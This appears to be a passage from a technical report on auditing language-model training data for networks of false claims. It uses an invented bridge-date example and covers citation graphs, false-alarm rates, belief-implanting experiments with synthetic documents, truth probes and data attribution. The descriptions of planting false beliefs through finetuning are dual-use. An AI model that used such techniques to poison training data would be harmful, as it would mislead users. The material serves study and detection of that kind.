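The 85% mostly reflects how well the models separated phishing sites from legitimate ones, though. About 98% of the labelled domains came from collections of phishing sites and legitimate sites for comparison, and fewer than 1% came from lists about misinformation. Many phishing sites vanish before a crawler reaches them, so their share of the test may have been lower. When Kondrup and colleagues trained a model on the misinformation labels alone and tested it on all types of site, it was right only 47% of the time, less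 often than if it had always given the same answer. In a separate test on news sites, the models predicted expert ratings between 0 and 1 with an average error of 0.107, while giving every site the average rating would produce an error of 0.167. The improvement is real but too small to establish whether a particular site is reliable, let alone a particular page.

The choice between sites and pages matters most when searching for circular citations. Software can easily find loops in a graph, but a graph of whole sites has far too many. A newspaper and Wikipedia link to each other on thousands of unrelated subjects, and hardly any of those loops involve a false claim. The auditor therefore needs a graph whose arrows connect individual pages that make the same claim.

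Even then, the loop may have a gap, because anyone who took the nickname "Brazilian aardvark" from Wikipedia could leave out where they had found it. To close the loop, the auditor has to add an arrow for suspected copying, based on the name having appeared in Wikipedia first. The graph must also include obscure pages. By default, Kondrup and colleagues remove domains with fewer than three links, which makes sense at their scale but could exclude a local history site that holds the only copy of the leaflet.

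### Origins, dates and owners

To trace a claim to its origin, the auditor follows the arrows until no earlier source remains. Sometimes this leads to a document that doesn't make the claim, as happened in Greenberg's citation network, or to a source that never entered the corpus. The leaflet about the bridge, for example, may exist only on paper. The auditor can still assign the documents that share its peculiar errors to one missing origin, as long as they record this as an inference.

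Dates help show which page copied which, but a web page can have several: the date printed on it, the date a crawler first saved it, and the date someone registered the domain. The printed date is the easiest to get wrong or fake. A crawl date proves only that the page existed by then. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing saved versions of the same page, which could show that a claim appeared in the comments years after the article. Impossible dates, like those in the bixonimania preprint, are a warning sign.

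Domain registration records, which are public through a service called WHOIS, can also reveal that many sites belong together. Hanley and colleagues grouped sites by their copying patterns and noticed 338 with names like southindynews.com that presented themselves as local news and largely repeated the same text. All had registered their domain names through the same registrar, and further investigation showed that a single company, Metric Media, owned and ran them. This is the clearest example here of a method finding coordinated sites at scale, and it required both automated grouping and human investigation.

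Neither clue alone would have been enough to show common ownership. A popular registrar has many unrelated customers, and sites can copy one another without sharing an owner. Common ownership affects how many origins a claim has, though it doesn't make the claim false. If one company publishes the same story on 338 sites, those sites count as one origin unless some of them did their own reporting.

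*CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) scores 2,672 domains from 0 to 1, using signals that include a domain's age, its popularity and how often fact-checkers have dealt with it. All the domains came from two existing lists of sites with labels such as "fake", "conspiracy" or "satire". The scores could help an auditor decide which of these sites to examine first, but they can't reveal a network whose sites are on neither list.

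Auditors also have to collect this evidence early. Hanley and colleagues warn that unreliable news sites often shut down soon after spreading their stories. Links disappear even faster than sites. In CrediBench, 49% of domains appeared in all three monthly graphs, but only 19% of links did. An auditor who starts a year after the crawl may no longer find the linking page or the ownership record, so it is safer to save both with the text.

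### Counting origins instead of documents

The bridge example shows how much depends on this work. Assume that 1871 and 1884 are the only possible dates and that both seem equally likely at first. Assume also that an independent origin is three times as likely to give a date if that date is right. Each origin for 1884 then multiplies the odds in its favour by three, and each origin for 1871 divides them by three:

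odds of 1884 against 1871 = 3^(origins for 1884 − origins for 1871)

If the auditor wrongly treats all fifty documents as independent, the exponent is 10 − 40 = −30, and the odds favour 1871 by 3³⁰ (about 200 trillion) to 1. If the auditor instead counts the actual origins of the same documents, six for 1884 and two for 1871, the exponent is 6 − 2 = 4, and the odds favour 1884 by 81 to 1.

The number three is an assumption, and real origins differ in quality. An engineer's completion certificate should count for more than a recollection written down fifty years later. But the reversal occurs with any value above one.

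The result depends much more on identifying the origins correctly. Suppose the auditor misses five paraphrases of the leaflet and counts them as separate origins. The false date, 1871, then has seven origins against six for the true date, 1884, and the odds favour 1871 by 3 to 1. The odds are the same if the auditor discovers that the six records for 1884 all go back to a single register, because the true date then has one origin against two. In this second case the auditor has made no mistake, but the evidence for the true date is weaker than it seemed, and only a better source could settle the question.

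Copying is also a matter of degree. A biographer who starts from the leaflet but checks a photograph of the opening ceremony adds some evidence, though less than a fully independent witness would. Counting the biography as zero is a simplification, so for important claims the auditor should read such documents instead of relying on the graph.

### Checking against an outside reference

The final step is to compare the claim with a source outside the network. In medicine, this can be a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triplets such as "aspirin / may treat / headache". Alber and colleagues built a screen using BIOS, a medical knowledge graph they had reduced to 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets. GPT-4 extracted triplets from a passage, and a smaller model looked for the closest concepts and relations in the graph. If the graph had no matching triplet, the screen treated the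 statement as potentially harmful.

The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. Its overall accuracy was 78.1%. These figures imply that it also flagged more than half of the harmless passages. If h is the share of test passages that were harmful, the screen missed 0.081h and wrongly flagged about 0.225h. These errors must add up to the 21.9% that it got wrong, so h ≈ 0.71. The wrongly flagged passages therefore made up about 16% of the test, and harmless passages made up 29%, which means the screen flagged around 56% of the harmless passages.

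Such a high rate may be tolerable for checking a medical model's output before anyone relies on it, which is the use Alber and colleagues intended. But most medical passages in a training corpus are presumably harmless, so most of the passages the screen flagged there would be good text.

Gaps in the reference cause part of the problem. Alber and colleagues also tried UMLS, a resource that links medical terms from more than 200 vocabularies. With it, they could confirm only about 11% of the true relations they tested, and it contained no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it. A screen that treats missing facts as false will flag whatever its reference leaves out, including new discoveries and rare conditions.

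The reference may also draw on the same sources as the corpus. Software compiled BIOS from papers and abstracts in PubMed, which is also the main source of medical text in The Pile. A claim that spreads through the medical literature, like the one about β amyloid that Greenberg followed, could therefore enter both. Likewise, if the auditor of the bridge example chooses the database with the mistaken entry as the outside reference, the wrong date, 1871, will pass the check.

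### Why most flags will be wrong

Even a fairly accurate search produces mostly false alarms when misinformation networks are rare. Suppose a corpus has a million claim groups, of which 1,000 belong to misinformation networks. A check that detects 90% of the bad groups and wrongly flags 5% of the others will produce 900 correct flags and 49,950 false ones, so about one flag in 57 is correct. At ten minutes per flag, one person would need more than four years of full-time work to review them all.

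| Check on the invented corpus | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 5% false alarms | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| Two such checks that fail independently, both of which must flag the group | 810 | about 2,500 | 24% |
| 91.9% detection, 56% false alarms, as calculated for the medical screen | 919 | about 560,000 | 0.2% |

Lowering the false alarm rate helps more than raising the detection rate. Raising detection from 90% to 100% would add only 100 correct flags. At 90% detection, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09% for half of the flags to be correct.

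A second check can cut the auditor's workload sharply, but only if its errors have different causes from the first check's. For example, a check for unusually similar wording and a check for unusually similar embeddings will both flag a wire story that two hundred newspapers legitimately reprinted, so the second adds little. A check of registration records is less likely to flag that story. The auditor can also review the most important claims first, such as those about drug doses, and accept that many errors in less important claims, such as the dates of bridges, will remain.

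### True claims with few supporters

The harm from false alarms depends on what the developer does with the flagged text. Deleting every group that the first check flags would remove nearly 50,000 sound groups from the invented corpus along with 900 bad ones. Some kinds of true claims would be lost more often than others, because a claim is more likely to look suspicious when it has few documents, no entry in the reference and only obscure sites behind it. Many true claims fit that description. A new scientific result often has only one origin at first, much local history also has only one, and languages with little text online have fewer documents to support any claim.

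The bridge's true date is a minority claim, so a rule that kept only the majority version would delete it, along with the contrary data in Greenberg's network.

Filtering by website also has drawbacks. Hanley and colleagues distinguished sites rated unreliable from others with 86% accuracy, using only the attitudes the sites expressed towards people, organisations and other subjects. Always guessing "not unreliable" would have been right about 75% of the time. More importantly, the classifier learned opinions, such as hostility to particular vaccine makers, so a developer who filtered by its output would remove viewpoints along with falsehoods. Hanley and colleagues also stress that unreliable sites publish many true stories and that reliable ones sometimes make mistakes.

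Developers can reduce these losses by removing copies instead of every document that makes a flagged claim. If they keep one document for each origin, the corpus has two documents for 1871 and six for 1884. Nobody has to decide which date is right, and if the flag was a false alarm, the corpus loses some repetition but keeps the claim. However, developers must identify the origins correctly, and removing copies may also remove useful variety, since models learn facts better from several differently worded documents. For claims that could hurt someone, such as a wrong drug dose, a developer may still prefer to delete the claim entirely after a specialist has read the documents.

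## Testing whether a model holds the false claim

An auditor who has found forty documents with the wrong opening date still doesn't know whether the model learned that date. Asking the model several times and comparing its answers catches guessing, but it doesn't catch a learned falsehood, because the model gives the same answer each time.

Semantic entropy, the measure of spread that Farquhar and colleagues developed, makes the problem easy to see. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls in group i, where all the answers in a group have the same meaning, the entropy in bits is

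H = − Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

| Ten answers to "When did the bridge open?" | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| Ten different years | 3.3 |
| Eight times 1884, twice 1871 | 0.7 |
| Eight times 1871, twice 1884 | 0.7 |
| Ten times 1884 | 0 |
| Ten times 1871 | 0 |

The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, so swapping the right year for the wrong one doesn't change the result. A threshold low enough to flag the third row would also flag the second, where the model is mostly right, and no threshold separates the last two rows.

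The method works well on the errors it was designed to detect. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues take this to suggest that arbitrary guesses are a main source of models' errors. But Farquhar said in a University of Oxford announcement (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

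High entropy can also mislead. One model, asked when a British television service was launched, sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The software put these answers in different groups and treated the model as uncertain, although the answers agreed. The same could happen with a model that alternates between "1871" and "May 1871", and an auditor might then mistake a learned date for a guess.

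*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces the number of answers the method needs for the same performance by 41% on average, but still targets arbitrary errors. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, address the repeated errors. When they asked Llama 3 8B each question from a standard set ten times, about 12% of its wrong answers were identical all ten times. They then finetuned the model to vary its wording, which also made its wrong answers differ more in meaning. On the same question set, the detection score rose from 0.705 to at most 0.759, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

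That improvement may not extend to misinformation networks. The experiment did not establish where the identical errors came from, and some may have been confident guesses. A model that has learned 1871 could word its answer in ten ways and still give 1871 each time.

Repeated answers are also less informative if they come from one long conversation. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured semantic entropy in long answers from four small models. Entropy was 28 to 34% lower for false statements that directly followed another false statement than for the first false statement in a run. In these later statements, the model was building on its own mistake and had not necessarily learned a falsehood in training, so an auditor should start a new conversation for each answer.

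Entropy is still useful alongside an outside reference. If the model consistently answers 1871 and a reliable record gives 1884, the error is unlikely to be a random guess, and how deeply the model holds it is worth testing.

### Using the claim and defending it

The belief-depth tests by Slocum and colleagues start from the idea that a claim a model holds should affect its work even when nobody asks about it. They implanted 24 false claims, each using synthetic documents that followed a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim was true. The description included background and consequences, much as the bridge network includes a matching biography and centenary.

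They also tried planting each claim by putting it in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, and by using AlphaEdit, a technique that changes selected weights to replace one association with another.

One of the claims was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether a model used this claim, Slocum and colleagues gave it three kinds of task:

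- practical work, such as writing code for a smart oven
- questions about consequences, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs
- rough estimates, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out

Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one.

They then tested whether the model would defend the claim. In one test, they told the model it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim. They also had Claude argue against the claim over four turns, pointing out contradictions.

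| Class of claim | Example | Used in related tasks | Held under challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Usually, but the original model's answers often fitted the false version too | Usually |
| Event before the training data end | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Usually | Usually |
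| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually | Usually |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less reliably | Often not |

The bridge's date would probably belong with the false events from before the training data ends, since 1871 is plausible and only other documents contradict it. But even a blatant error could affect a model's answers well beyond the original claim. The model trained on the false law of gravity also gave different estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

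Comparing finetuning with other ways of planting a claim shows why one kind of test is not enough. Models that received the claim in the system prompt used it in related tasks about as readily as the finetuned models did, but often abandoned it when challenged. Models that Slocum and colleagues told to pretend the claim was true also did well on direct questions but poorly when told to scrutinise their reasoning. Challenging a model can therefore help distinguish a claim it has learned from one it uses only because of its prompt.

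Direct questions are an especially poor measure of how deeply a model holds a claim. When Slocum and colleagues made the synthetic documents more varied without adding more of them, the model's answers to direct questions hardly changed, but the model used the claim much more in related tasks. If asked for the date, a model trained on forty paraphrases of one leaflet and a model trained on forty different kinds of document might both answer 1871, and the difference between them would appear only in tasks where the date affected something else.

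A high rate of false answers is weak evidence of learning unless a model without the network's documents gives fewer of them. The events that Slocum and colleagues chose from after the original model's training data ended were surprising, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria. The original model would often have predicted the false version, in which the event didn't happen, anyway. It also declined to answer about half of the direct questions on these events, while the finetuned models declined about 20%.

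How the judge handles unclear answers can also change the result. Suppose that of twenty answers about the bridge, six fit 1871, two fit 1884 and twelve could fit either. Slocum and colleagues leave out ambiguous answers, which would give a rate of 6/8, or 75%. Counting all twenty would give 6/20, or 30%. An auditor should report both rates, because the first shows which date the model prefers when its answer depends on one, and the second shows how often the false date affects what a user sees.

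Another useful check is to ask about the claim in a language that none of the network's documents use. A false answer is good evidence that the model has learned more than a particular wording. A correct answer is harder to interpret, because the false claim may have failed to carry over to that language. Slocum and colleagues wrote all their documents in English, but the models gave the false answers about as often when asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean. Churina and colleagues had found weaker transfer to Russian in much smaller models with a different kind of training.

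### More reasoning, same answer

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model would notice a false belief if it thought for longer. They used Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and implanted six claims: two blatant errors, two subtle ones and two false events dated before the end of the training data. They tried four ways of making the model reason longer, including asking for up to 30 steps, telling it to think as if it had a full working day, and forcing it to use a fixed number of tokens. They also asked it to consider whether its knowledge was reliable and whether the claim conflicted with other facts.

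None of the four methods consistently reduced belief in the false claims. The model sometimes mentioned the right answer and rejected it. In one case it wrote that 350°F was common advice for baking cakes, but still settled on 450°F. It switched between the true and false versions while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. These switches tended to be towards the truth for blatant errors, but away from it for more plausible claims.

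The longest reasoning in this test was only about 1,200 tokens, or roughly 900 words, because the model began to repeat itself beyond that. Slocum and colleagues also suggest that developers have not trained models to question their firmly held beliefs, so a model with such training might do better. For now, an auditor can't rely on telling a model to "think carefully before you answer" to expose a false belief.

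Reasoning can expose a contradiction only if the model also knows something that conflicts with the claim. In the bridge network, the biography and the centenary both agree with 1871.

### Truth probes

For the third part of their test, Slocum and colleagues examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They trained a standard truth probe on 200 general-knowledge questions with known answers. The probe learned to tell true statements from false ones using the activations in one of the model's layers, which are its successive stages of processing.

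An auditor would apply such a probe to two statements about the bridge, one with each date. If the probe classifies the 1871 statement as true and the 1884 statement as false, the model's activations favour the network's false date; if it does the reverse, they favour the correct one. If both statements get the same classification, the result shows no clear preference, perhaps because the model has learned nothing about the bridge.

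The probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false for most of the implanted claims, but not for the most blatant errors. However, it gave much the same result for claims in the model's system prompt, which the model often abandoned when challenged. A standard probe can therefore support the behavioural tests but can't replace them.

An adversarial truth probe is a stricter test because researchers train it specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, rather than training it on general knowledge. If even this probe fails, the falsehood resembles genuine knowledge, at least as far as a simple classifier can detect.

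Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment also included 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every topic. The probes detected the blatant and subtle errors, but failed on all the implanted events dated after the training data ends and on three of the five dated before.

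The implanted true facts were an important control because, without them, a probe could do well by recognising which topics had appeared in synthetic documents, whether or not the claims were false. When Slocum and colleagues removed these facts, the probes were better at detecting false events from before the training cutoff, though some of these events still passed as true.

Even with this control, detecting a claim does not mean that the model disbelieves it. Slocum and colleagues found that an adversarial probe responded partly to signs of hypothetical scenarios and to how ordinary a text was. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text did, and the probe may have relied on this difference. Real documents about a bridge would probably not contain those extra words, so a probe trained on planted claims could be worse at detecting a date learned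 from a natural network.

### Words for "false" inside the model

Researchers can also examine activations by translating them into words. Sutradhar and Roger, in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation in a middle layer would push the model towards. They gave the model a statement, took the ten most strongly favoured words in each of several middle layers, and counted how many were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. They did this because a model may represent a statement as false without its answer showing this.

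They tested this on Qwen3-8B and on versions of it that they had each finetuned on 10,000 synthetic documents about one false fact.

| Model | Statement in the prompt | Average number of falsity words among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | False | 0.534 |
| Original model | True | 0.007 |
| Model finetuned on a false fact | The same false fact | 0.006 |
| Model finetuned on a false fact | False facts from the other models' training | 0.324 |

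After finetuning, the implanted false claim produced as few words related to falsity as a true statement did in the original model. Other false claims still produced these words, so the model had not stopped registering falsehoods altogether.

However, the drop from 0.534 to 0.324 suggests that training on one false fact also weakened the model's signal for unrelated ones. Sutradhar and Roger saw a larger drop in models they had trained to accept any fact placed in a marked part of the prompt. For ordinary false statements outside that part, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34. A low count could be a general side effect of finetuning, so an auditor should also check how the model responds to well-known falsehoods.

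Sutradhar and Roger also compared the counts with how often models held each claim when challenged, again using models that received the claims in the marked part of the prompt. One model held claims with more falsity words less often, with a correlation of −0.37. In another, the correlation was close to zero. The count therefore can't yet reliably predict which false beliefs a model will abandon when challenged.

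For a minor bridge, a low count for 1871 on its own would mean little, because a model that has no information about the bridge has no basis for registering any date as wrong. The auditor should also measure the counts for 1884 and for an implausible year such as 1650. A low count for 1871 and high counts for the other two years would suggest that the model holds the network's date. Low counts for both 1871 and 1884 would be inconclusive.

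### When nobody knows what the false claim is

Most of these tests begin with a suspected claim. An auditor without one could run a truth probe over a long list of statements, but the probe would label the model's false beliefs as true. Someone would still have to check which of the statements labeled true are actually true.

One measurement doesn't require asking about the false claim. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional and recorded the probability they gave to "real". They used 24 real things, such as the Irrawaddy River, and 24 invented ones of matching kinds, such as the "Ondari River". The score is the average probability for the real things minus the average for the invented ones, so 1 would mean perfect separation and 0 would mean none.

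The original model scored 0.938. The 25 models that each learned one false fact scored 0.620 on average. Almost all of the change came from the invented things, whose average probability of being real rose from 0.008 to 0.343. The average for real things hardly changed, going from 0.946 to 0.963. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning also stayed about the same, so an ordinary evaluation would not have shown the effect.

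An auditor could take a drop like this as a sign that recent training had made a model more likely to accept things that don't exist, but could not use it to identify the false fact. Measuring the drop also requires an earlier version of the model for comparison. The drop appeared after concentrated training on thousands of documents about one claim, and forty documents scattered through an ordinary corpus might not cause any measurable change.

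Slocum and colleagues found two other possible ways to discover an implanted claim. Asking a model whether it held any surprising or unconventional beliefs often revealed the claim, probably because the synthetic documents so often presented it as surprising. The tourist leaflet about the bridge would not do that. The researchers also compared a small model's average activations before and after finetuning, using 2,000 web texts unrelated to the claim. When they translated the difference into words, many concerned the claim. Mixing more ordinary pages into the training data weakened this signal.

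| Method | What it could tell an auditor who doesn't know the claim | What it could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Which questions the model answers by guessing | Whether a steady answer is true |
| Related tasks and challenges | Little, because someone has to choose the subject first | Where to look |
| Standard truth probe | Which statements on a list the model treats as true | Which of those are actually false |
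| Adversarial truth probe | Which statements resemble known implanted falsehoods | Whether a statement that passes is true |
| Falsity words | Which statements the model registers as false | Which false statements it accepts |
| Real and invented things | Whether training has made the model accept invented things more readily | Which documents or claims caused this |
| Question about surprising beliefs | Possibly the claim itself, if training presented it as surprising | Whether the model holds other, unremarkable falsehoods |
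| Activations before and after training | Possibly the subject of the new documents | Whether those documents are false |

None of these methods is likely to reveal a wrong date for a minor bridge to an auditor who examines only the model. When the network of false documents is in a pretraining corpus, it makes more sense to search the corpus for suspicious claims first and then test the model on them.

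### A test set for the bridge

Once the auditor suspects that the model holds 1871 as the opening date, a short set of questions can test this. The auditor should ask each question at least ten times, always in a new conversation with retrieval switched off. Only the direct question and the challenge should mention the opening date. For the age question, suppose the engineer was born in January 1840.

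| Question | Answer that fits 1871 | Answer that fits 1884 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question: In what year did the bridge open? | 1871 | 1884 |
| Flood: In 1878 a flood stopped the town's ferry for a week. How could carts get across the river? | Over the bridge | They had to wait or cross elsewhere |
| Engineer's age: The bridge's engineer was born in January 1840. How old was he when it opened? | 31 | 44 |
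| Challenge, after an answer of 1871: Are you sure? Reliable sources give a different year. | Repeats 1871 | Changes to 1884 |

Each question would name the bridge and the town. The judge should see both versions of history without knowing which is true, and should be able to mark an answer as unclear. Sutradhar and Roger used this kind of judge in their tests of related tasks, following Slocum and colleagues.

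The direct question shows which date the model usually gives. Ten answers of 1871 would be strong evidence of a preference, but not of certainty. A model that gives 1871 three quarters of the time would still produce ten in a row in about 6% of tests. The answers also can't show whether the model uses the date for anything else.

The flood question tests that only if the auditor also asks it about floods in 1868 and 1890. Otherwise, a model might answer "over the bridge" just because towns on rivers usually have bridges. If the model holds 1871, it should have the carts cross by the bridge in 1878 and 1890 but not in 1868. If it holds 1884, they should cross by the bridge only in 1890. If they cross by the bridge in all three years, the model isn't using either date, and the answer about 1878 is no evidence of a false belief.

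Wording matters here too. "Did the flood of 1878 damage the bridge?" would be a poor question because it assumes that the bridge already existed. A model that holds the correct date might still answer as if it did, and the auditor would wrongly count the answer as support for 1871.

An age of 31 fits the false date and 44 fits the true one. Any other age may be an arithmetic error, so the auditor should include a similar calculation with both years supplied. The model could also have memorised the age from the false biography, so before relying on this question, the auditor should search the corpus for documents that give the engineer's age at the opening. The same problem rules out a question about the centenary, because the network's anniversary notices already give 1971. The flood question is better evidence if no document in the network mentions who could cross the river in 1878.

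The challenge leaves out the correct year because a model could repeat "1884" from the question without having learned it. Sutradhar and Roger challenged the model twice and counted a claim as held only if the model gave it at first and again after both challenges. The auditor can do the same, and should also challenge the model about another bridge whose date is well documented. If the model abandons both dates, it may abandon any answer when challenged. If it abandons only 1871, it probably holds that date weakly. If it replaces 1871 with a third year, it has dropped the false date, but there is no evidence that it learned the true one.

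The results may conflict. A model that answers 1871 when asked directly but has the carts wait in 1878 may have learned both dates, with the false one tied to the wording of the direct question. If a model answers 1884 but gives the engineer's age as 31, it still has part of the false history, which an auditor who asked only the direct question would have missed. If the model answers 1871, has the carts cross by the bridge in 1878 but not in 1868, calculates an age of 31 and keeps its date when challenged, the auditor has good reason to say that it believes the bridge opened in 1871.

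## Tracing a false answer to its documents

A model that gives 1871 as the year the bridge opened may have learned the date from documents that the search missed rather than from the forty it found. An assistant may also have retrieved the date, so the auditor should check whether the answer comes from the weights or from retrieval before tracing it.

### Weights or retrieval

The quickest test is to ask the question with web search on and then with it off. If the assistant answers 1871 only with search on, the date came from a page it retrieved, and the training corpus is the wrong place to look. If it answers 1871 both ways, the weights alone can produce the date. If it answers 1871 only with search off, search is correcting an error stored in the weights, and the error will return whenever a search finds nothing useful. The test works only if no other outside text reaches the model, such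 as an uploaded file or notes from earlier chats.

Answers that cite retrieved pages need tracing too, because a link below an answer doesn't prove that the answer depended on that page. The auditor can remove the page from the search results and ask again several times to see whether the answer changes. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) uses measurements of such dependence to train models to report what they relied on. A model receives a question and outside information, such as a retrieved passage or another AI's answer, then answers and names the pieces it used. Software measures which pieces influenced the answer, corrects the model's statement to match, and finetunes the model on the corrected version.

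Comparing models whose training data end at different times can also help. Suppose the false date first appeared in documents from 2023. A model whose data end in 2022 can't have learned it from them, so if that model also answers 1871 with search off, it must have learned the date elsewhere or guessed. If only newer models give the date, the documents are a plausible cause, but newer models also differ in size, post-training and the rest of their data. The auditor should ask the same models about similar bridges that had no new documents in 2023. If only the answer about this bridge changed, a general difference between the models is a less likely explanation.

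An error found in only one source can show where a model learned something. Suppose the leaflet misspells the engineer's name and the mistaken database entry spells it correctly. A model that produces the misspelling with search off has probably learned from the leaflet or its copies. It could still have learned the date from the database, so the misspelling doesn't show where the date came from. A correct spelling proves little, since the model could have learned it from any other document.

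### Matching the words

Data attribution means estimating which training documents caused a given output. The most direct approach is to look for the output's words in the corpus. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a system that does this for the OLMo models, whose developer publishes all of their training data. For the largest of the three models it covers, this means 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. The system works in five steps:

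1. Find the longest passages in the answer that also occur word for word in the corpus.
2. Keep the passages that are long or contain rare words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each passage.
4. Merge overlapping passages, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer.

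The search is fast because the index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it, so software can look up a passage the way a person looks up a word in a dictionary. In a test on 98 conversations, tracing an answer took an average of 4.5 seconds. A human expert gave the top-ranked documents an average relevance score of 1.90 on a scale from 0 to 3. That score measures only how well the documents match the answer's topic, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of an answer.

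Exact matching would give an incomplete picture of the bridge network. If all 31 documents from the leaflet share a sentence with the model's answer, OLMoTrace shows a random ten of them. It finds a paraphrase only if the paraphrase shares some other passage with the answer verbatim. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found a similar weakness in tracing computer code. After the researchers renamed variables, OLMoTrace's ranking score on excerpts longer than 15 tokens was 30 to 45 points below another method's.

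The matches may also lie outside the part of the answer that matters. For example, an auditor could find sources for everything a model writes about the bridge except the year. When *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the OLMoTrace method to a model's moral judgments, 86% of the matched text was in the model's reasoning and about 1% was in the decision itself. Some imbalance is expected because decisions are short.

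### Estimating a document's influence

Influence functions estimate how an answer would change if one document had been missing from training, without retraining the model. The basic formula is

influence(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

Here d is a training document, q is a question together with the model's answer, and L is the loss. The formula has three parts:

- ∇L(d) is the gradient of the loss on the document. It gives the direction in which training on the document pushes the weights.
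- ∇L(q) is the gradient of the loss on the answer. It gives the changes in the weights that would make the answer more or less probable.
- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss on the whole corpus curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, reduces the score for changes that the rest of the corpus strongly resists.

A high score means that removing the document should make the answer less probable. Suppose a model has only two weights and the answer's gradient is (2, 1). Document A has the gradient (1, 3) and document B has (3, 0). Without the Hessian, A scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5 and B scores 2 × 3 = 6. If the curvature is 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second, dividing each term by its weight's curvature gives A a score of 2/4 + 3 = 3.5 and B a score of 6/4 = 1.5. B now scores lower than A because its gradient affects only the first weight, which the rest of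 the corpus constrains tightly.

The formula relies on assumptions that don't hold for language models. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that it assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, while developers usually stop earlier. The effect of removing one document also varies between training runs. The Hessian is also too big to compute, since a model with 8 billion weights would need a table with 64 billion billion entries. Researchers therefore use approximations.

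In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) applied such an approximation, called TrackStar, to a complete pretraining corpus. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million web passages. They compressed the gradient of each passage to about 65,000 numbers and scaled all gradients to the same length, so that long or repetitive passages would not dominate. They also reduced the weight of features that many test questions shared, such as their standard wording. The resulting index took up 87 terabytes.

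### Stating a fact and changing an answer

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts and compared it with BM25, a standard keyword search that gives more weight to rare words. They checked whether any of the ten top-ranked passages stated the fact. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on each of these passages and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

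| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Keyword search was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar was better at finding passages that changed the answer. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, while those TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90%. Many of the influential passages mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects. A page that often mentions a city, for example, can make the model more likely to name that city in any answer. So the documents with the greatest measured influence on the answer "1871" for the bridge might include pages about other events of that year.

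The test closest to an auditor's task used 1,592 questions that the model got wrong. For 28.5% of them, the ten most influential passages included one that supported the model's answer. Many of these answers were defensible, such as calling Ricky Gervais an actor when the expected answer was "comedian". Most of the other influential passages matched the question only in part, which suggests that the model was often guessing. When it answered that "Présent" was in English instead of French, one of the top passages repeated a notice that an entry was "only available in English". A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that some document stated the error.

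Sindlinger and colleagues tested three gradient methods on facts that a model learned when its training data included the relevant sentences, but not when they were left out. At most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained both parts of the fact, even though the ranking used the known correct answer and a wrong alternative to isolate it. For a model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was at most 26%. Their models were small, and they traced each answer through a sample of 5 million other sentences, so the figures may not apply to large models.

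A false answer is harder to trace when many documents repeat the claim. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, finetuned a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts and varied how many documents taught each one. With one document per fact, the method from *TRAK* (2023) ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With fifty differently worded documents per fact, fewer than 10% of the right documents ranked in the top fifty. EK-FAC, another gradient method, fell from 70% to 45%.

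The training loss is part of the reason. A token's gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the model gives "1871" a probability of 0.99 in the leaflet, this factor is 0.01, and the decisive token contributes very little to the leaflet's gradient compared with the other tokens. The standard gradient therefore becomes less useful for locating a network's claim as the model learns that claim better.

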